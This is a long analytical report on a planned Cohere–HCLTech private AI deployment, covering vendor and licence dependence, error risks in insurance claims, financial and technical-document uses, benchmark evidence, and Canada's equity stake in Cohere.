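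The chips are the most obvious dependence and the hardest to remove. Nvidia, an investor in Cohere, makes both the H100 and the B200. North also runs on AMD GPUs, which AMD advertises in *Enterprise Agentic AI* (2026). A second supplier helps with shortages and prices, but both companies are American, so one set of export controls could cover them. Chips already in the bank's basement would keep working after an export ban, but the bank would have trouble when they failed or it needed more.

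Customers with private deployments depend less on the developer's schedule for updates. On a hosted service, the developer decides when to retire an old model. Cohere's *Release Notes* show that in September 2025 the company withdrew the tools for customising several models on its service, and customers lost access to the versions they had already customised. In April 2026 it retired five older models, and requests to them began to fail. A bank running its own copies could have kept using them until it was ready to switch.

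This independence creates extra work, because someone has to download, test and install each new version. An offline site may run for months without the latest security fixes. Command A+ was trained on material up to April 2025, so its answers will not reflect later changes in the law unless the search supplies them.

Cohere gets more power from the licence than from the technology. Its *Client License Agreement*, dated July 2026, covers customers who get Cohere's products through a resale partner. HCLTech and Cohere have not disclosed whether HCLTech will resell on these terms. If it does, customers will have agreements with both companies. They will pay HCLTech and get their licence from Cohere.

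The licence is "revocable". The customer has to send in usage reports, without confidential content, and accept audits on ten days' notice. A customer running the software offline would still owe these reports, so Cohere would still receive some information about its use. The customer may not modify the products, and the agreement counts patches and bug fixes as modifications. A customer that doesn't pay the partner may lose the licence, and when the agreement ends the customer must return or delete its copies.

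Installed software might well keep running after that, because Cohere's documentation describes the licence key as a way to download containers, not as something the model checks before each answer. But a regulated bank could hardly rely on software it had no right to use.

The agreement also makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether the output is accurate and where a person should review it. An insurer that wanted a promise of testing would therefore have to get it from HCLTech.

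Cohere's best reply is that anyone can download the weights of Command A+ under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification and which the developer can't revoke for people who keep to its terms. Cohere (2026) argued in its launch announcement that this gives organisations transparency and control, and the argument is strong. If Cohere went out of business or came under hostile ownership, the bank could keep running the model and pay anyone to maintain it. The same model can therefore come with two very different licences, and a customer that buys the commercial version for its support and legal protection would be wise to keep a copy of the open one.

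The open licence does not cover North or Compass, where the bank would have built its connections, access rules and agents. Embed also ties the bank to Cohere, though less visibly, because another developer's embedding model would produce numbers that can't be compared with Embed's. Changing models would therefore mean converting the entire archive again. Rerank is easier to replace because it reads the original text each time and stores nothing in the index. The large language model is the easiest part to replace, and the customer is more likely to get stuck on the parts around it.

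Cohere estimates that setting up a private deployment takes less than a day. That may be true of installing the containers, but it can't include connecting decades of records and access rights. Cohere offers solutions architects, machine-learning specialists and customer success managers to help during the rollout, though in this partnership HCLTech would presumably do much of that work, with staff and legal obligations of its own. Engineers from either company may need temporary access to fix a fault, and the bank can limit that access by supervising each session and closing the account afterwards. The bank could test how dependent it is on the two companies by asking its own staff to install an update and recover from a failed server without calling either one.

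## The three planned uses: insurance claims, financial analysis and technical documents

Claims review is the most demanding of the three applications the partners have named. EconoTimes describes it as checking insurance claims against rules that vary by jurisdiction. Ontario and Quebec have very different rules for car accidents, and Germany's differ from both, so a model would have to assess the same collision differently depending on where it happened.

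### One collision in Toronto, Montreal and Hamburg

Suppose Anna stops at a red light on 20 October 2026 and the car behind hits hers. Repairs cost 9,000, in dollars or euros depending on the city. She has whiplash without a fracture or nerve damage, needs physiotherapy costing 2,400, and misses six weeks of a job that pays 1,200 a week. Both drivers live in the city where the accident happens and insure their cars there.

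In Toronto, Anna's own insurer handles almost everything, starting with deciding who was at fault. Under the Government of Ontario's *Fault Determination Rules* (1990), a driver who hits another car from behind in the same lane is 100% at fault. The insurer must ignore the weather, including ice on the road. Because Anna was not at fault, her insurer pays for her car through what FSRA, the province's insurance regulator, calls direct compensation. Drivers have been able to opt out of this cover since January 2024, so the insurer has to check that she still has it.

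Her insurer also pays for treatment, under the Government of Ontario's *Statutory Accident Benefits Schedule* (2010). Anna's whiplash counts as a minor injury, which has a limit of $3,500 plus tax, and her physiotherapy fits within it. The limit is $65,000 for more serious injuries and $1 million for catastrophic ones. The $3,500 limit would no longer apply if a doctor had documented a neck condition before the accident and her health practitioner gave compelling evidence that the condition would prevent a full recovery under that limit.

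Lost pay is harder, because on 1 July 2026 Ontario made income replacement optional, where it had been a standard part of every policy. If Anna bought a new policy after that date, she has the benefit only if she chose it. If she renewed an old policy after that date, the benefit carried over unless she agreed in writing to drop or change it. If her policy has not yet come up for renewal, she normally still has the old benefit.

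The weekly payment is either the figure in the policy or 70% of gross weekly income minus any other income replacement, such as sick pay, whichever is lower. Seventy per cent of $1,200 is $840, but the standard figure before July was $400, so $400 applies. The first week is unpaid, which leaves five weeks, or $2,000. Anna gets nothing if she gave up the benefit at renewal.

She can't claim for pain and suffering either. Ontario law allows these claims only for death, permanent serious disfigurement or permanent serious impairment of an important function, according to the law firm Bogoroch. For claims that meet this threshold, FSRA's *2026 Automobile Insurance Indexation Amounts Guidance* (2026) sets a deductible of $47,913.01, which does not apply to awards above $159,708.71. In 2025 that cutoff was $155,965.54, so a system that used last year's table would treat an award of $157,000 as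 payable in full, when the injured person should receive about $109,087.

In Montreal, two bodies pay. The SAAQ, Quebec's public automobile insurer, compensates residents for injuries whether or not they caused the accident, and nobody can sue for bodily injury. It would deal with Anna's physiotherapy and lost pay. Under Quebec's *Automobile Insurance Act* (1977), the income replacement indemnity is generally 90% of net income after the first week. According to the law firm Lavery, the Supreme Court of Canada kept the SAAQ as the only source of compensation in *Godbout v. Pagé* (2017), even where the victims also blamed their medical team or the police for what happened after the accident.

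Anna's private insurer in Quebec deals only with the car. Fault affects that claim, but not the one for her neck injury. According to the AMF, the province's financial regulator, a driver who was not liable for a collision collects under the civil liability section of her own policy if the industry's Direct Compensation Agreement covers the accident.

In Hamburg, the other driver's insurer pays. Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a vehicle liable for harm caused by its operation, and the Insurance Contract Act lets Anna claim directly from the keeper's liability insurer. German courts presume that a driver who runs into the car ahead was at fault, but the driver can rebut this, for example by showing that the other car had just cut in. Ontario instead assigns a fixed percentage of fault for rear-end collisions.

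The German insurer may also receive claims from three parties for one injury. Anna's employer normally has to pay her wages for the first six weeks of sickness, and can then recover them from the person who caused the injury. Her public health insurer pays for the physiotherapy and can recover that cost too. Anna claims for her car and for pain and suffering. In Germany, she can claim for pain and suffering even if the injury isn't permanent. A model that discarded the employer's letter as a duplicate would leave out a valid claim for six weeks' pay.

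Under section 249 of the German Civil Code, Anna may claim the estimated cost of repairs without having the car repaired, but the payment then excludes value-added tax. If the €9,000 estimate includes tax at 19%, she receives 9,000 ÷ 1.19, or about €7,563. A system would be wrong to reject her claim because she sent no repair invoice.

| | Ontario | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for Anna's car | Her own insurer | Her own insurer | The other driver's insurer |
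| Who pays for physiotherapy | Her own insurer | The SAAQ | Her health insurer, which recovers the cost from the other driver's insurer |
| Who pays for lost wages | Her own insurer, if she has the benefit | The SAAQ | Her employer, which recovers the cost from the other driver's insurer |
| Pain and suffering | Only for death or permanent serious injury, with a deductible on smaller awards | Only through the public plan | Claim against the other driver's insurer |
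| Main documents | Policy and endorsements, accident report, repair estimate, benefit application, disability certificate, employer's form, treatment form | Policy, accident report, repair estimate, Direct Compensation Agreement | Accident report, repair estimate, medical certificates, wage records, letters from the employer and health insurer, comparable court awards |

### Where a model could apply the wrong rule

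Search software finds passages with similar meanings, and the rules of neighbouring provinces are very similar in meaning. A question about who pays for physiotherapy after a rear-end collision would match both the Ontario and the Quebec material. Command might then write a fluent, accurately cited answer based on the wrong province's rules.

The term "no-fault" makes this worse because people use it in two ways. Quebec's injury plan is "no-fault" because it pays regardless of who caused the accident, but the AMF notes that people also use "no-fault accident" for a collision in which the insured driver was not liable. Infoassurance's *Claim settlement* says few people know that the province combines a public no-fault system for injuries with a private, liability-based one for vehicles. A model trained on a lot of casual writing about Quebec insurance has probably learned the same confusion.

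Cross-border accidents are even harder. Ottawa, Ontario, and Gatineau, Quebec, face each other across a river. If Anna lives in Ottawa and someone hits her car in Gatineau, Ontario's direct compensation does not cover the damage, because it applies only to accidents in Ontario. She would need optional collision cover. If she is injured, she may be able to choose between Ontario benefits and those a Quebec resident would receive, provided she meets several conditions and has received nothing under Quebec law.

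If a Gatineau driver is hit in Ottawa, the SAAQ still covers her injury because the Quebec plan follows residents outside the province, as JuriGo explains. Her car qualifies for Ontario's direct compensation only if her insurer has filed an undertaking with the Ontario regulator, FSRA, which publishes a list of insurers that have. The system therefore needs data on where the accident happened, where the driver lives, where she insured the car, and whether her insurer is on that list.

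It can make the same kind of mistake with dates. For accidents in Ontario since 1 July 2026, the car insurer pays for physiotherapy even if the driver has a workplace health plan that would cover it. Before that, the workplace plan paid first, as it still does for medication. An insurer's archive will contain years of training material and settled claims that follow the old rule, and perhaps a few months of material that follows the new one. FSRA lists 31 forms and other documents affected by the July changes, including the benefit application, the disability certificate and the standard policy itself.

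People also get these rules wrong. Harper Grey's *An automobile insurer cannot bring a subrogated claim for property damage* discusses an insurer that paid for damage to a truck and then joined the truck's owner in suing the other side in Ontario. Ontario law bars the insurer's claim, though such a claim would be ordinary in many places.

The obvious protection is to take the jurisdiction and date from fields in the claim file before searching, then search only the rules that apply. Conventional software could also handle some rules without a model. Ontario's fault rules, for instance, are close to a lookup table. In a three-car chain collision, the middle driver is 50% at fault for hitting the car in front if all the cars were moving, and not at fault if only the last car was moving. A model would still have to extract from the drivers' statements whether the middle car had stopped, and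 an error there would carry into the fault calculation.

### How small error rates add up

A claim can go wrong when the system extracts facts from the file, when it retrieves the rules and documents, or when it applies the rules. Suppose the system extracts the facts correctly in 97% of claims, retrieves everything it needs in 95%, and applies the rules correctly in 95%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them on the partners' planned product. If the errors are independent, the share of claims with no fault at any step is:

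0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.875

Out of 10,000 claims, about 1,250, or one in eight, would contain at least one error, even though each step looks good on its own.

The errors probably would not be independent, because a bad scan can spoil both the extraction and the search, putting several errors on the same claim. The number of faulty claims could range from 500, if the errors overlapped as much as possible, to 1,300, if they never overlapped. The figure that assumes independence is therefore close to the worst case for these three rates, and an insurer could reasonably hope for somewhat fewer faulty claims.

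However, "95% on rules" could refer to each rule or to all the rules in a claim. Anna's claim in Toronto needs at least five rules: fault, direct compensation, the treatment limit, income replacement, and the order in which insurers pay. If the system applies each one correctly 95% of the time, it gets all five right only about 77% of the time. With the same extraction and retrieval rates, the share of sound claims drops to about 71%. A buyer should ask whether a supplier's accuracy figure refers to a rule, a document or a whole claim.

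Human review would catch some of these faults. An adjuster who reads the draft beside the cited regulation should notice a misread limit or a payment for the unpaid first week. She is much less likely to notice a missing document, such as the form on which Anna gave up income replacement, because the draft would still look complete. A number miscopied from a scan is just as hard to notice unless she opens the scan.

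If reviewers caught 80% of the faults, about 250 of the 10,000 claims would still go out wrong. At ten minutes per claim, the review would take nearly 1,700 hours. Reviewers may also pay less attention as the system improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality. Those with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately than those with a weaker one, apparently because they relied too much on the AI. An insurer could check for this by having adjusters decide a random sample of claims without seeing the draft.

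Among the errors that remain, underpayments would be easier to notice than overpayments, because claimants who receive too little have a reason to complain and few people complain about receiving too much. Tribunals Ontario's *Amendments to the Statutory Accident Benefits Schedule in Effect July 1* (2026) confirms that claimants can still appeal to the province's Licence Appeal Tribunal, and late benefits generally earn interest of 1% a month. An Ontario insurer normally loses the right to recover an overpayment if it doesn't ask for the money back within 12 months, unless the claimant was dishonest. Reviewers therefore need to check specifically for overpayments.

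Before any of this, the insurer should test the system on old claims. If the system got about one claim in eight wrong, a random sample of 500 would measure that error rate to within roughly three percentage points. But if cross-border accidents were 1% of claims, the sample would include only about five. The insurer would have to add more of them, since those are the claims a model is most likely to get wrong.

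### The evidence on claims

Few controlled tests cover whole insurance claims, probably because the files contain medical and financial details that insurers can't publish. The closest good evidence comes from legal research, where software also has to find the right rule for a place and a date. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues put more than 200 questions to commercial tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. Some concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and others contained a false premise. Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research about 42%. The tools gave false or wrongly supported answers between 17% and 33% of the time.

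The researchers tested 2024 versions, and today's tools are almost certainly better. But the suppliers had decades of specialist experience in law and excellent archives to search. Retrieval reduced invented answers compared with a general model but was far from eliminating them. An insurer with a messier archive would need to test its own system before assuming it would do better.

Insurers' own accounts are more positive. In 2025 the German insurer Allianz described Project Nemo, an Australian system in which seven AI agents process claims of up to A$500 for food that spoiled during power cuts. Allianz reported an 80% reduction in processing time, with an employee still approving each payment. These claims are a sensible place to start because they involve small sums and few rules, but we can learn little from them about more complex claims, such as those for whiplash.

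The consulting firm McKinsey (2025) gives a larger example from Aviva, a British insurer that introduced more than 80 AI models in its motor claims business. McKinsey credits the models with cutting 23 days from liability assessments in complex cases and saving more than £60 million in 2024. This is closer to Anna's claim. But McKinsey sells this kind of work, the programme also changed how staff handled claims, and many of the models predict or sort rather than write text. The account has no control group and doesn't give the share of claims decided correctly.

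Neither story involves Cohere or HCLTech. HCLTech has a separate partnership with the software company Neutrinos to expand the use of AI in claims operations, so HCLTech may offer insurers something other than Cohere's software.

### Financial analysis and the Royal Bank of Canada

"Analysing sensitive financial information" could mean almost anything a bank does. A realistic example is checking whether a borrower has kept to the terms of its loan. Suppose Hartley's loan agreement requires its debt to stay below 3.5 times its annual earnings. Hartley has debts of $70 million and reports earnings of $21 million, a ratio of 3.33, which appears to be within the limit. But if those earnings include a one-off gain of $2 million that the agreement excludes, the relevant earnings are $19 million and the ratio is 3.68, which breaches the agreement. The hard part is finding the agreement's definition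 of earnings and connecting it to the gain, which may be in a note at the back of the accounts.

Researchers have tested AI on financial analysis much more than on claims, because listed companies publish their accounts. For the *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), Antoine Bigeard, Langston Nashold and colleagues worked with people from banks and investment firms to write 537 questions, ranging from simple look-ups to financial modelling. The agents could search the web and American company filings. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly at an average cost of $3.79 a question. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting about 61% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark, and newer models should do better again.

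A bank buying Command can't assume it will get these improvements. Command A+ has modest scores on general tests, so the older results may be a better guide to its performance than the latest ones. The bank could, however, connect a stronger model to North.

Poor documents cause a different kind of failure. In *Expect the Unexpected* (2025), Kiran Kamble, Melisa Russak and colleagues asked 24 models about long company reports, then repeated the test with misspelled questions, badly scanned text, and missing or irrelevant documents. A good model should answer despite the misspellings and decline when the document is missing. OpenAI's o3-mini coped best with the altered questions but fabricated information in 41% of the tested cases. A model from the company Writer was best at declining but failed to keep its answers reliable in 17% of cases. Writer's staff ran the study, so their own model's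 result deserves some caution, but the trade-off between answering helpfully and declining when information is missing is real. A bank will usually prefer a system that declines too often to one that fabricates answers.

Neither test used private loan files. Models may have seen public accounts during training, which would make the scores too high. On the other hand, the agents in the first test had to find the right file, while a bank's analyst usually starts with it open.

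Cohere's best-known deployment at a bank is with the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), the country's largest. In January 2025 the two companies announced that they would jointly develop North for Banking, a version of North for financial services, and use it securely inside RBC. RBC's involvement is encouraging because a large bank has the staff to examine a supplier closely and a lot to lose from a leak. But the announcement described plans and gave no figures for accuracy, number of users or hours saved.

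RBC later told investors that it expected AI to produce between C$700 million and C$1 billion of value by 2027. That figure can't show whether North for Banking works, because it is a forecast and covers all of the bank's AI, much of which has nothing to do with Cohere. A comparison of work by analysts who used North and similar analysts who did not, checked by separate reviewers who didn't know which was which, would be more useful evidence. A bank has good reason to run such a test privately but is unlikely to gain much by publishing it.

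### Technical documents in manufacturing

Technical documents are unusually hard to search, even though finding a page in a manual sounds like the easiest of the three uses. Nobody's compensation depends directly on the result, and a technician can open the page and check it.

Suppose a technician needs the tightening torque for a bolt on a pump, model KP-4410-D. The archive also has manuals for the KP-4410-B, which looks the same but uses a different bolt. Embeddings struggle with part numbers as they do with loan numbers, so keyword search is close to essential in a factory. It helps less if the manual is a scan and the text-recognition software misread the "D" as a "0".

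The answer is probably in a table, where the row might give "85" while the unit appears in a heading on the previous page. If the software splits the table into two passages, the search may return the number without the heading, and the model may answer "85 newton-metres" when the correct value is 85 foot-pounds. The technician would then tighten the bolt about a quarter less than she should.

Drawings are even harder for a system to read. An exploded view shows the parts separated, each with a number that refers to a list elsewhere. To identify a part, the system has to follow a line from the part to its number, then find that number in the right list. Converting the page to plain text removes the line. Parse's weaknesses with formatting and charts suggest that a factory should test it carefully on drawings too.

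Old versions of documents may be the most dangerous problem, because everything appears to work. The 2019 and 2024 editions of a manual could be identical except that the torque changed from 85 to 70 after some bolts broke. Their embeddings would be almost the same, so the search would have little basis for preferring the new one. The old edition can't just be deleted, because it may still apply to pumps built before a certain serial number. The system needs to identify which pump the technician is working on, and someone must have recorded which edition covers it.

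*DesignQA* (2025), by Anna Doris, Daniele Grandi and colleagues, supports this caution. It tested AI models with more than a thousand questions based on the rulebook of a student racing-car competition, along with computer models and engineering drawings of a real car. The AI models struggled to find the relevant rules reliably, recognise parts in images and check drawings against the rules. The study used AI models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old, but a rulebook is tidier than a factory archive.

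*ViDoRe V3* (2026), a test of document search led by the French company Illuin Technology, is more recent and closer to the planned use. It has about 26,000 pages, including industrial and energy documents, and roughly 3,100 human-checked questions. Search tools that work from page images did better than those that use only extracted text, and reranking improved the text results considerably. The models that wrote the answers still had trouble with material other than text. These results are partly favorable for Cohere, which offers the Rerank model and whose Embed and Command models can process images. They also suggest that a factory should be wary of a system that converts every page to text and discards the image.

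Suppliers again report time savings. Siemens, the German engineering company, reported in 2025 that pilot users of its maintenance assistant spent on average 25% less time on unplanned repairs. The saving is believable, given how long people spend looking for manuals. But Siemens sells the assistant, and an average time does not show how often technicians received out-of-date instructions.

### Which use is best supported, and what sovereignty adds

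Financial document analysis has the strongest evidence of the three uses. The tests are large, scores have improved quickly, and a major bank is working with Cohere. The evidence supports using the system to find figures and definitions in a known set of documents for an analyst to check, but not letting it decide on its own whether a borrower has broken a loan agreement.

Technical search comes second. The test results are less favourable, but a technician can often see at once that a page shows the wrong pump, and a factory can start with one product line whose manuals are in good order. Claims review comes last, at least if it means working out what an insurer owes. Sorting incoming claims and listing missing forms would be much easier to justify, and would leave the payment decision to a person.

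Almost none of this evidence concerns sovereignty. The time saved comes from search and from a model that reads quickly, and an American model running in an American cloud could save as much time, or more if it were better. Private deployment can, however, let a company use AI on documents it would otherwise keep from any outside supplier.

Suppose a bank could save 100 hours a week with the best hosted model and 80 with Cohere's Command on its own machines. If its lawyers allow either, choosing the private system gives the bank more control but saves 20 fewer hours a week. If they forbid the hosted model, the private system is worth the full 80 hours. The benefit of sovereignty depends almost entirely on what the company would be allowed to do without it. Another developer's downloadable model could also save some of those 80 hours, so not all of them can be credited to Cohere.

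Anonymising data may be a cheaper way to get permission. *Risks of RAG* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Alessandro De Leonardis, chief information officer of Armundia Group, thinks banks can use outside models safely only if they anonymise sensitive data before sending it out. This could work for routine letters. It is less convincing for a loan file, because the debts, the industry and the date of a factory fire may identify the borrower even without a name, and deleting those details would ruin the analysis.

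Finance probably gains the most from private deployment for this reason. For insurance, the benefit varies by place. Ontario insurers hold disability certificates and treatment plans for injured drivers, while in Quebec the SAAQ compensates injured drivers and a private car insurer needs to see much less of this information. In manufacturing, the benefit depends on the document. Unreleased designs and secret process settings are worth protecting, but a pump manual that anyone can download from the maker's website is not. A factory that mostly needs help with such manuals could buy the best search it can find and worry much less about where it runs.

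## Canada: a government shareholder, and the law on data and AI

The banking supervisor and privacy law mostly determine what a Canadian bank may do with an outside supplier's model, though American law can matter too. None of these rules gives Cohere an advantage for being Canadian. Canada's federal government has funded the company, bought its software and agreed to become a large shareholder.

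### How Ottawa came to back Cohere

The Government of Canada (2025) made its first big commitment in March 2025, when it finalized up to C$240 million for a C$725 million project to give Cohere more computing power in Canada. Cohere is to be the main tenant of a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, that the American company CoreWeave builds and operates, according to *Strategic Response Fund*, a statement by the federal innovation department (ISED). Some Canadian data centre operators complained that public money was helping an American rival. A senior official told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that Cohere chose the operator and that no other Canadian AI company was large enough to justify a new facility on its own.

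On 19 August 2025, two federal ministers signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere. The two sides agreed to look for uses of AI in the public service and to build up Canada's ability to use and export the technology, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* reports that the memorandum was not binding and had not yet led to any contracts.

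Ottawa has since become a small customer of Cohere. In February 2026, it became public that Shared Services Canada would use Cohere's technology in the government's internal AI assistant (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant*). This was Cohere's first publicly disclosed federal contract.

ISED also arranged for up to 1,400 public servants to use North (Hemmadi, *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department*). The 12-month contract is worth C$965,790 (CanadaBuys, *Cohere Inc. (North) for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*), or about C$690 per person if it covers all 1,400. ISED awarded it without a competition. According to The Logic, the department had earlier tried both North and a competing platform it had developed itself. A comparison of the two would interest any bank considering North.

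Several federal bodies owned shares in Cohere before the government decided to buy any directly. The Business Development Bank of Canada invested in September 2025, joining Export Development Canada and the Public Sector Pension Investment Board (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere raises another US$100M as BDC joins backers*). These bodies make investment decisions with some independence from ministers.

On 29 October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a cabinet-level decision to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere in return for shares. This is roughly 1,650 times the value of ISED's contract for North. The investment is probably the largest federal equity investment ever made in a single private technology company, according to Scott (2026), in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*.

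### What Cohere promised, and who can enforce it

*Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists what Cohere agreed to do. By 2030 it will create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. It will stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada. It will also invest in Canadian research partnerships, create opportunities for students and recent graduates, and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

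The promise about headquarters is narrow because a company can have more than one headquarters. In a job advertisement, Cohere describes itself as "co-headquartered in Toronto and San Francisco". It could keep the Toronto office and its Canadian incorporation while most of its growth happened elsewhere. The published list also doesn't cover who may own a majority of the shares or where Cohere must keep its model weights. The computing doesn't have to belong to a Canadian company either, and Ottawa has already accepted an American operator in the Cambridge project.

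The government says it will pay in stages and require regular reports on Cohere's progress, so it could presumably withhold a later payment if Cohere fell behind. This threat is serious while much of the money is unpaid, but it weakens with each payment and ends with the last one, which might come before the 2030 deadlines.

Any stronger powers would be in the investment agreement. *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state-owned company that negotiated the agreement, declined to disclose the terms. Outsiders can't tell whether Ottawa has a board seat, a veto over a sale of the company, or a right to get its money back if Cohere breaks a promise.

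Regardless of the agreement, Ottawa can review foreign investments on national security grounds under the Investment Canada Act, and can block them or order the buyer to sell. It could use this power to stop a foreign takeover of Cohere, but not to stop Cohere's managers from hiring in San Francisco.

A bank that buys from Cohere because the company is Canadian should not rely on any of this. The bank is not a party to the government's agreement and would almost certainly have no right to enforce it. It could instead ask for a clause in its own contract that lets it leave without a penalty, and with help switching, if Cohere changes owners or moves out of Canada.

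### The financing round and Ottawa's share

Ottawa's money is part of Cohere's "Series E", its fifth main round of private financing, which has a target of up to C$7 billion. Cohere (2026) announced the "initial close", meaning a first group of investors had completed their commitments while the round stayed open to others. Cohere would not say how much it had secured, but its chief financial officer told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it", according to *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E* (Dina, 2026).

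Schwarz Group, the German retailer that also backed Aleph Alpha, leads the round. The other new investors besides the government are Bell Ventures, part of the Canadian telephone company Bell, and Bullhound Capital. Inovia Capital, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures had already invested in Cohere, according to *AI company Cohere valued at $35.7B as Canada’s government takes a stake* (McIntyre, 2026).

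Cohere puts its valuation at C$35.7 billion. Calculating Ottawa's share requires knowing whether this figure includes the new money. A shareholder's percentage is its investment divided by the "post-money" valuation, which is the company's value before investors pay (the "pre-money" valuation) plus their payments.

Bloomberg's numbers, as Dina reports them, settle the matter fairly well. They put Cohere at US$20.5 billion before the new money and the full round at up to US$5 billion, which makes US$25.5 billion together. Bloomberg also converts Ottawa's C$1.6 billion to US$1.14 billion, so a US dollar is worth about C$1.40:

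US$25.5 billion × 1.40 = C$35.7 billion

The C$35.7 billion therefore appears to include the whole round, and Ottawa's share would be:

C$1.6 billion ÷ C$35.7 billion ≈ 4.5%

If the valuation had excluded the new money, the share would have been 1.6 ÷ (35.7 + 7), or about 3.7%. The 4.5% assumes that Ottawa invests the full amount at this round's price and that the round reaches its target. If Cohere raised only C$6 billion, Ottawa's share would be 4.6%. New shares issued later, to pay staff or buy other companies, would reduce Ottawa's share.

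An ordinary 4.5% shareholder shares in the gains and can vote, but the other owners can easily outvote it. Any say Ottawa has in whether Cohere stays Canadian must therefore come mainly from the special terms that the government has not published.

### The objections to the stake

Adam Chambers, a Conservative member of Parliament, asked why Cohere needed the government as a shareholder. He argued to McIntyre that if the terms were good, Canada's large pension plans and technology investors should have been willing to put up the money. Subtracting Ottawa's contribution from the target still leaves C$5.4 billion, which gives his argument some support.

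Others object to the government investing so much in one company. Scott notes that the investment is triple the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which the government created to take stakes in promising firms. Finance minister François-Philippe Champagne defended the approach, calling Cohere "a poster child of what you want to do" and saying that scale matters in strategic industries. He added that other countries support their own AI champions (Riehl, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*).

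Champagne explained why Canada might want a champion, but not why private investors couldn't have paid for it. A better answer to Chambers is that Ottawa was buying the promises on jobs, computing and headquarters, which a pension fund would have had little reason to ask for. The value of the deal then depends on whether the government can enforce those promises. It has asked taxpayers to trust that it can, but the terms should be public, at least in outline.

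The price is also open to question. Cohere's pre-money value has nearly tripled in 13 months, from US$7 billion in September 2025. Cohere told investors and the press that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, grew by more than 165% in the year to September 2026. If the two periods are close enough to compare, the price per dollar of revenue has risen by only about 10%. This makes the increase look less extravagant, though the 2025 price may have been too high. For Ottawa to double its money, Cohere would have to be worth about C$71 billion, or more if it issues new shares in the meantime.

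Carney said the government was investing on a "commercial basis" alongside private companies (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). The private investment is mildly reassuring, but Nvidia, Bell and Schwarz could all profit from Cohere's growth even if they paid too much for its shares, because Nvidia sells the chips that Cohere's models run on, Bell provides Cohere with data centres, and Schwarz has its own cloud business. The participation of financial investors is better evidence of whether the price was fair, but several of them already owned shares and had an interest in seeing the value rise.

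Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a policy group, raised a broader problem when she said that Ottawa is becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator of the same ..." (quoted in Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*). The government has little direct financial reason to favour Cohere, since its stake would gain only about C$4.50 for every C$100 that a federal contract added to the company's value. The political temptation is larger, because ministers who have put C$1.6 billion into a company will not want to see its software lose to a competitor's in their own departments.

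The objection became more concrete in November, when MPs questioned Patrick Pichette. He heads Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency meant to speed up the government's use of AI and support Canadian technology companies through federal purchasing. He had been a director of Cohere and a partner at Inovia, which invests in Cohere, and a year earlier he had urged Ottawa to declare the company a national champion.

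Pichette told MPs that he had left Cohere's board when he took the job and had had no contact with the company since (McIntyre, 2026, *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*). He said he would put his Inovia investments "in the coming weeks" into a blind trust, which someone else manages without telling him what it holds. The agency's chief operating officer will handle decisions about Cohere. These are sensible precautions, but the officer works in the agency that Pichette runs, and everyone there knows his opinion of Cohere. Competitive tenders with published criteria would reassure a rival supplier more.

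Cohere's foreign investors have also attracted criticism. Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, asked what guarantees would keep the company's technology and operations in Canada, and what would happen if someone bought it. Carney had said when he announced the investment that Cohere would stay Canadian. BNN Bloomberg's *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (2026) reports this alongside Cohere's April statement that the merged company would be "anchored in" both Germany and Canada. The two statements are compatible if "Canadian" means incorporated and headquartered in Canada, which is all the published conditions require.

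Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called the investment a vote of confidence in Canada's ability to build world-leading technology (Trinh, 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*). He can reasonably argue that a company competing with much richer American developers can't raise enough money at home. Owning shares doesn't give a foreign investor the right to read a customer's files. The more realistic danger is that large investors push for a sale, or block a decision that would help Canada but hurt them.

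### What Canadian rules require of a bank or insurer

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's banks and many of its insurers. Its Guideline E-23, on the risks of using models, takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI published the final version in September 2025 to give institutions time to prepare. The guideline covers both AI and the statistical formulas that banks have used for decades, including models bought from suppliers.

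Under E-23, an institution has to keep a list of its models and rate the risk of each. People who did not build the model should review it before use, and the institution must then monitor the model until it is retired. The amount of work depends on the risk. Two tools that run on the same copy of Command could get different ratings. A tool that finds clauses in loan agreements for an officer to read would probably get a fairly low rating. A tool that drafts decisions on injury claims would get a higher one, because its mistakes affect what people are paid.

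Private deployment helps with this because the bank can finish reviewing a new version before switching to it. But the bank will also need to know what Cohere trained the model on and where it tends to fail. The bank can run as many tests as it likes if it has the weights, but they don't include a list of the training documents.

OSFI's outsourcing rules are in Guideline B-10, on third-party risk, which has applied since May 2024. A bank remains accountable for work it gives to a supplier. It must investigate the supplier and its important subcontractors, secure audit rights, and plan how it would leave, most thoroughly for critical services. If HCLTech signed the contract and Cohere supplied the software, the bank would have to investigate both companies. Cohere's standard licence for customers of its partners is revocable, so a bank that depended on North for a critical service would need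 better terms or a credible replacement.

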